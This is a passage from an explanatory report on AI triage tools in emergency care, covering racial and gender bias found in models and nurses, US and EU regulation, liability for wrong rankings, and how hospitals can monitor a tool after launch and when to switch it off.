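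The audit's result on psychiatric history also differs from the UT Southwestern result. Adding a psychiatric diagnosis moved 14.2% of children up and only 1.7% down in the untrained Qwen model. The two studies used different patients, models and tasks, so a hospital can't assume that a label that caused harm in one test will cause the same harm in its own tool.

Race made a clearer difference with adult patients. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave five models 120 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, changing only the patient's race. The triage level changed in 6% to 11% of answers. Where it changed, the version with a Black patient usually got the more urgent level. The narrowest margin was 63 to 26 and the widest was 99 to 11. They also had groups of five copies of a model discuss each case before deciding, in four arrangements. All 20 combinations of model and arrangement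 still gave the Black version a more urgent level on average, by at most 0.07 of a level.

Nurses' triage levels differ in the opposite direction by about the same amount. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,829 visits for five common complaints at seven emergency departments in the Mass General Brigham system. For chest pain, nurses gave White patients an average level of 2.55, Black patients 2.62 and Hispanic patients 2.68, where a higher number means less urgent. Nearly all of these patients were at level 2 or 3, so the 0.07 gap between White and Black patients means that about 7 more in every 100 Black patients were at level 3 instead of level 2. Black patients also got less urgent levels for abdominal pain, nausea and falls, but not for shortness of breath.

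The models were given identical patients, but the nurses saw patients who differed in age. White patients had a median age of 56 and Black patients 41, and chest pain is more often a heart attack in older people. But among patients under 50, the gap for chest pain was still 0.06. Physicians also billed for more work on Black patients with chest pain than on White ones. This makes it less likely that nurses gave Black patients lower levels because their illness was milder, although physicians may also order more tests when unsure of a patient's history.

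Two opposite biases won't necessarily cancel out when a nurse uses such a model. The averages might become equal, but the Black patients the model moves up may not be the ones the nurse ranked too low. Some would get a more urgent level than they needed while others with real emergencies kept waiting.

Removing bias from a model is also difficult. Wang and colleagues found that telling a group of copies of a model to be fair left the gap between demographic groups unchanged. Deleting demographic words before the final decision did not change it either, because the copies' earlier answers already reflected those words. The gap shrank by 67% to 94% when each copy read about the same patient with a different demographic description and all the copies compared answers in every round.

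### How the errors get in

One source of low rankings is the triage levels that nurses assign. A model that learns from records like those at Mass General Brigham will learn to put some Black patients with chest pain at level 3. Aljohani and colleagues trained their model partly on 117,247 cases labelled with nurses' levels, and they warn that it may have learned the nurses' bias. Their audit can't rule this out. Suppose nurses write shorter notes when they interview a patient through a relative, and also tend to rank that patient too low. The model will learn that a short note means a mild problem. It will then give the same wrong level whether or not the record mentions an interpreter, so it will pass the audit.

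Training a tool on recorded outcomes avoids relying on nurses' opinions, but those outcomes are only a proxy for need. The best-known example comes from outside triage. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), as described by Aljohani and colleagues, examined a widely used program that selected patients for extra care. The program used a patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Spending had been lower for Black patients than for White patients who were no sicker, so the program gave Black patients lower risk scores.

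A triage tool trained on hospital admissions can rank patients too low in the same way. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients from each of two neighbourhoods are ill enough to need a bed, but physicians admit 90 from the first and only 70 from the second, where fewer people can afford a stay. The tool will predict an average risk of 9% for the first neighbourhood and 7% for the second. If the threshold for a more urgent level is 8%, typical patients from the second neighbourhood will get a less urgent level for the same illness. Checking the tool against the hospital's admissions wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions match them exactly.

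The measure Sax and colleagues used has this weakness too, because it counts a patient as correctly triaged when the nurse ranked them too low and the physician then failed to treat them.

Missing medical history matters because triage tools rely on history more than nurses do. In California, patients outside Kaiser's health plan had a 15% higher risk of undertriage than members. Kaiser had little information on most of them, and they made up 90% of the patients who had no score for existing illness. Nurses made these errors even though they could ask patients about earlier illnesses. A risk-score tool can't ask, and may score a patient with an empty list of medical problems as healthy.

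Tests of language models in Thessaloniki showed that staff there mostly left out vital signs when a case was clearly minor. A tool that learns this pattern will rank any patient without vital signs as less urgent, including a frightened child who wouldn't sit still for the measurement. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers children who came in for mental or behavioural problems, a group in which such difficulty is likely. Their heart rate or breathing rate was missing in 3,847 visits (4.9%). The researchers couldn't judge whether nurses had triaged those children correctly, so the accuracy figures exclude them.

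Language models may be less affected by such gaps. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found these models more robust than conventional machine learning to missing data and to changes in the mix of patients.

Some patients having an emergency describe symptoms that don't sound urgent. Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that triage software can spot a likely heart attack but fails a woman who reports only that she feels "just off". This is an opinion essay, but it fits the evidence that language models focus too heavily on the chief complaint, which in such a case contains little information.

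A better-documented problem arises when symptoms fit a common, less alarming explanation. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same case of persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex. The table shows how often each model sent young patients to an emergency department.

| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
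|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain without a tumour, which mainly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still included a tumour or other growth among the possible diagnoses. This difference disappeared among patients aged 65.

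The models were right that this condition is more common in young women, but wrong to base urgency on the most likely diagnosis, because the same symptoms can come from a tumour and only a scan can tell them apart. The models even rated the severity about equally for both sexes. Wong ran each version 30 times, so the gap doesn't come from one unusual answer. But the test used a single set of symptoms, so it can't show how often young women with other complaints are also ranked too low.

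Language barriers reduce the information a triage tool receives. At Mass General Brigham, nurses gave less urgent levels to patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or nausea if their first language wasn't English. Joseph and colleagues suggest that using an interpreter takes up much of the short time for triage, so nurses ask a relative to translate or cut the interview short, and miss details. Among the children with behavioural problems, nurses undertriaged 10.4% of those whose families preferred Spanish and 8.3% of those whose families preferred English. Neither comparison accounts for every difference between the patients, and in California, people whose first language wasn't English had a 5% lower risk of undertriage after adjustment. The size of the problem probably depends on how easily a nurse can get an interpreter.

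If nobody translates a patient's symptom, a triage tool can't take it into account. Aljohani and colleagues' audit adds the words "requires interpreter" to a record but leaves the rest intact, so it tests how a model responds to those words and doesn't measure the harm caused by an incomplete history.

### Can a consistent tool be fairer than people?

Supporters of AI triage reply that nurses already rank patients unequally, and that a tool at least treats identical records the same way. TriageGO doesn't use race as an input, so two patients whose records differ only in race get the same recommendation. Joseph and colleagues themselves suggest machine learning as a way to make triage fairer, provided that the training data doesn't include biased records.

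Romero Milà and Coggan offer some support for this. They compared nurses' levels with an algorithm's and found that the gap between racial groups was concentrated among patients whom the algorithm rated low-risk but the nurse ranked higher. Nurses ranked White patients higher in this way more often than Black and Hispanic patients with comparable problems. Among patients whom both rated high-risk, the gap was smaller or absent. The researchers project that using the algorithm's levels could reduce the disparity with little effect on how fast patients move through the department.

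If that explanation is right, much of the racial gap in average triage levels comes from overtriage of White patients. A tool that removed this overtriage would shorten the wait for everyone placed behind those patients, but it wouldn't find many more emergencies among Black patients. The explanation can't be complete, because Sax and colleagues found more undertriage among Black patients when they judged urgency by the treatment patients later received. It also relies on the algorithm to identify low-risk patients. If the algorithm underestimates some patients' risk, nurses may have been right to move them up.

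Nurses can also bring the disparity back when they override the tool's recommendations. If they raise the triage level more readily for White patients, the final levels will be unequal even if the tool is neutral. A fair test therefore has to use the final levels assigned in a working department.

Few studies have measured how AI triage tools affect equity in practice. Ashour and colleagues, who reviewed digital triage studies published up to the end of 2025, describe the equity findings as projections that depend on assumptions, not observed outcomes. The main exception is *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), which reports on TriageGO's effect on equity in the Yale departments that adopted it. Three of the study's seven authors list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, which belongs to the same group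 as the tool's maker. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, an advertisement for a talk by the project's leaders, claims more accurate detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", but gives no figures for any group.

The claim is plausible, since nurses had the most room to improve with the patients they used to miss most often. A narrower gap between groups would also be better evidence than the shorter stays at Yale, because a change of season could easily shorten everyone's stay but is less likely to bring the groups closer together.

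Better detection of the most urgent patients doesn't show which patients were moved to the least urgent levels. After the TriageGO launches at Yale, nurses assigned many more patients to level 4 or 5, which often means the fast track. At a department where staff chose fast-track patients without AI, high-acuity Black patients were 40% more likely to be sent to the fast track, according to *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system*. To show that TriageGO avoids this disparity, researchers would have to count how many critically ill patients in each racial group it helped send to the fast track.

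## Approval, responsibility and monitoring after launch

Hospitals are mostly responsible for counting the critically ill patients whom a triage tool helps send to the fast track. Regulators review such software mainly before it goes on sale, and in the United States some triage tools appear to have reached emergency departments without that review.

### What clearance of a worklist tool means

In the US, the FDA regulates worklist tools as "radiological computer aided triage and notification" software, a category it created in 2018 and wrote into the federal regulations in an order published in January 2020. These tools are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Makers apply through the FDA's 510(k) route by showing that a new tool is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

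The regulation, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, allows these tools to notify clinicians of a possibly urgent scan, but not to mark the suspicious spot on the image or remove any scan from the queue.

Makers have to report how much sooner clinicians open the prioritised scans and how accurate the algorithm is, with confidence intervals. They also have to break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment (FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*). These requirements don't include patients' health or the longer waits Mastrianni and colleagues predicted for urgent conditions that no tool covers.

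### When a triage recommendation counts as a device

The rules are less clear for software that recommends a triage level to a nurse. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January 2026, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
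- It works from medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A risk-score tool probably meets the conditions on inputs, because the FDA generally doesn't count one set of routine vital signs as a pattern. The condition on recommendations is harder to meet, because the FDA treats a single specific output as a directive. However, under the revised guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

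The FDA doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. In its examples, the FDA reaches different conclusions about otherwise similar software depending on how urgent the decision is.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
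| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

The FDA also counts stroke and sepsis alerts as devices, along with software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger centre. Software that advises patients directly, such as a symptom checker, doesn't qualify for the exemption. A language model can qualify if it gives the clinician enough information to review its recommendation.

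None of the examples is a tool that assigns an emergency triage level. At a public briefing in March 2026, officials said that an acute-care setting doesn't by itself make software a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still qualify for the exemption (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)). The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

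The most natural reading of the guidance is that a tool recommending all five triage levels is a medical device, because its output identifies the patients who can't wait, even though choosing between levels 4 and 5 may not be urgent. This is an inference from guidance that is not legally binding, and a maker could argue otherwise.

Cooley, another law firm, objects to the reasoning behind the time condition. Its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair. Newer trials show that physicians follow wrong advice, but they didn't test whether urgency makes this worse. The FDA's simpler point, that a clinician in a hurry can't review much, doesn't depend on the 2004 paper.

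### TriageGO and KATE

TriageGO does not appear to have FDA clearance. Its maker markets it as a decision-support tool that "supports the triage nurse" (Beckman Coulter's *TriageGO*), and there is no known announcement of a clearance. A hospital can check by asking the maker for a 510(k) number or a written explanation of why the tool doesn't need one.

KATE's maker has an FDA breakthrough designation for a related product, KATE Sepsis, which screens for sepsis at triage (Dharma, 2023, *Mednition receives breakthrough device designation for sepsis AI solution*). The designation gives the maker faster review and more contact with the agency, but doesn't allow it to sell the product as a cleared device. It also doesn't cover KATE's recommended triage levels. In 2026, Medical Device Network still credited the company with only the designation. The medical publisher epocrates reports that the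 FDA has cleared a different sepsis tool, which monitors hospital inpatients.

Without clearance, a hospital can't assume that the FDA has examined the maker's evidence, so it should ask to see that evidence. Lack of clearance doesn't show that either tool is unsafe.

### The European rules and their new date

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in its annex of high-risk uses, in the same entry as classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for dispatch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on this entry.

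Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 sets duties for the organisation using the system, here usually a hospital. It must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
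- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the maker if it appears to present a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also softens a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

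The high-risk requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. A triage tool could be both a medical device and a use named in the annex, so a hospital should plan for the earlier date of December 2027. The Commission has also proposed that the requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. It is unclear whether that would exempt a device that the annex also covers. Until December 2027, European patients depend on medical-device law, ordinary negligence law and whatever oversight hospitals choose to provide.

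### Who answers for a wrong ranking

If a tool recommends level 4 for a patient with early sepsis, the nurse accepts it, and the patient collapses in the waiting room, the nurse, the hospital and the tool's maker could each be responsible. Courts appear to have said little about AI triage so far, so the best guides are official rules and older cases about emergency departments.

The UK Supreme Court decided *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* in 2018. A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, and bleeding inside his skull caused permanent brain damage. The court held that the hospital trust had breached its duty by giving him misleading information, even though the receptionist wasn't a clinician.

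The case suggests that a hospital can't avoid responsibility for what happens at its front desk by blaming the person or system that gave the information. But the decision binds only UK courts, and the court didn't have to consider software or a nurse who accepted its advice.

Makers can be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient still has to show that the tool was defective, and one wrong prediction may not be enough, because even good models are sometimes wrong.

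Calling a tool "support" implies that the nurse makes the decision and is responsible for it. That is reasonable only if she can check the recommendation in the few minutes she has for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that errors persist even with established five-level scales because nurses process so much information under time pressure.

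A nurse can still do some of the oversight in that time. She can notice how ill the patient looks, see that the tool has used the wrong heart rate, and override the level. But she can't work out whether the model weighed everything correctly. Saleem and colleagues note that a clinician can add up a traditional risk score mentally, but no training lets anyone do the same with a model that uses hundreds of inputs. They also warn that a plausible explanation can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate.

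A nurse can therefore meet a duty to observe the patient and use her own judgement, but not a duty to verify the model. A fair division of responsibility would hold her responsible for what she could reasonably have seen or asked. The hospital would be responsible for choosing the tool, setting its thresholds, staffing the triage desk and monitoring the results. The maker would be responsible for defects and undisclosed limits. This is a proposal rather than settled law, so hospitals should write the division into their policies and contracts before launch.

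### Silent running and local thresholds

Hospitals can't count on makers or published studies for a monitoring plan. Saleem and colleagues found weak plans for detecting drift, the loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Several of the tools they reviewed had no stated plan for updates.

Monitoring should begin with silent running, in which the tool processes real patients' data but nobody in the department sees its recommendations. Staff can then find technical faults, such as vital signs that arrive only after the nurse has saved the triage level. They can also measure the tool's accuracy without affecting anyone's treatment, and get a baseline for later comparison. Silent running can't show how nurses will respond to the recommendations.

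The length depends on the number of critically ill patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, a hospital needs

0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246 critically ill patients.

If 3% of visits involve critical illness, a department with 200 visits a day needs about six weeks to see 250 such cases, and one with 20,000 visits a year needs about five months.

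The hospital should then use these results to recalibrate the model if necessary and choose its thresholds. It should record who chose the thresholds, how many emergencies would have been missed with them during the silent period, and which results after launch would count as a warning. If it changes the thresholds substantially, it should run another silent test, preferably on patients whose data wasn't used to choose the new ones.

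### Checks after launch

Once nurses can see the recommendations, the department needs several routine checks:

1. Every week, a senior nurse and a physician review patients at levels 3 to 5 who died, entered intensive care or had emergency surgery. They also review those who went home and were admitted within 72 hours, and look again after 30 days for late diagnoses. They judge the right level from the triage information before seeing what the tool recommended. A small random sample of other low-ranked patients helps to find errors that left no obvious trace.
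2. Every quarter, analysts compare missed emergencies by age, sex, ethnicity, language and main complaint, because an average can hide a group that the tool ranks too low. European hospitals will find this easier since the 2026 amendment, which extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias to organisations that use AI systems.
3. The system logs the nurse's provisional level, the recommendation, the final level, the inputs and the software version. Besides helping to investigate errors, the log can reveal nurses who have stopped engaging with the tool.
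4. Nurses regularly practise triage without the tool. In an outage or when essential data are missing, the screen should say so plainly and show no recommendation, since a default level could look like a real one.

For a worklist tool, the radiology department should also track the waits for unflagged scans and for urgent conditions that no tool looks for.

Some faults show up quickly. At Yale, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from about 24% to 35% after TriageGO's launch. In a department with 200 visits a day, that would raise the daily number of such patients from 48 to about 71. At the old rate, chance alone would usually produce between 36 and 60. A department could notice such a shift within a day or two, but it would take far longer to learn whether patients were less safe.

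### Why a rise in undertriage can take months to detect

By the stricter count of Sax and colleagues, nurses undertriaged about 1.1% of visits in California. Suppose a department starts at that rate and wants to detect a rise after launch. The approximate number of visits it needs in each period, before and after, is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, with the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 1.1% to 1.4%,

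*n* = 7.84 × (0.0109 + 0.0138) / 0.003² ≈ 21,500 visits.

| Rise in undertriage | Visits needed in each period | Time after launch, 200 visits a day | Time after launch, 20,000 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% to 1.2% | 178,000 | 2.4 years | Almost 9 years |
| 1.1% to 1.4% | 21,500 | 3.5 months | 13 months |
| 1.1% to 2.2% | 2,100 | 11 days | 5 to 6 weeks |

A department would soon notice if the undertriage rate doubled. But if it rose to 1.4%, the busier department would undertriage about 65 additional patients before it had enough data to test for the change, and the test would still have a one in five chance of missing it. Waiting for late diagnoses adds another 30 days. If the rise affected only a group that makes up 5% of visits, the same test would take about six years.

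Hospitals can detect a rise sooner by pooling their data. Kaiser's 21 Californian departments together had about 2,900 visits a day, so they could detect a rise to 1.4% across the system in about a week. But pooled data can hide a failure at a single department, so each department also needs its own case reviews.

Checking a tool more often isn't enough by itself, because it also produces more false alarms. If a hospital tests the tool every month and raises an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than one time in 20, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

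A running total, called a CUSUM chart, works better for repeated checks. A department with 6,000 visits a month would expect 66 undertriaged patients at a rate of 1.1% and 84 at 1.4%. Each month, the department subtracts the midpoint, 75, from the actual number and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. The total tends to stay near zero if the rate is still 1.1%, but if the rate has risen to 1.4%, it grows by about 9 a month and would typically pass a limit of 20 in the third month. The hospital can test different limits on its past records to see how often each would have caused a false alarm.

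### When to switch the tool off

The rule for switching off should exist before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation or a contract to defend. It should also name people with the authority to act, including at night:

- The nurse in charge of the shift turns the tool off immediately if it mixes up patients, uses old data or stops responding properly.
- The department's lead nurse or physician pauses it within a day if the maker has changed the model without warning, or if the share of patients at any level shifts sharply without explanation.
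- The same leaders pause it if the running total passes its limit, or if case reviews find two serious errors with the same cause.

A bad flu season or a change in record-keeping could also raise the undertriage rate, and pausing the tool doesn't prove that it was at fault. If the tool was helping nurses recognise critically ill patients, keeping it off could put patients at risk, so the hospital should set a deadline for finding the cause and deciding whether to restart it.

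The hospital should run a changed model silently again before restarting the tool. The same applies to routine updates and to a new prompt for a language-model tool.
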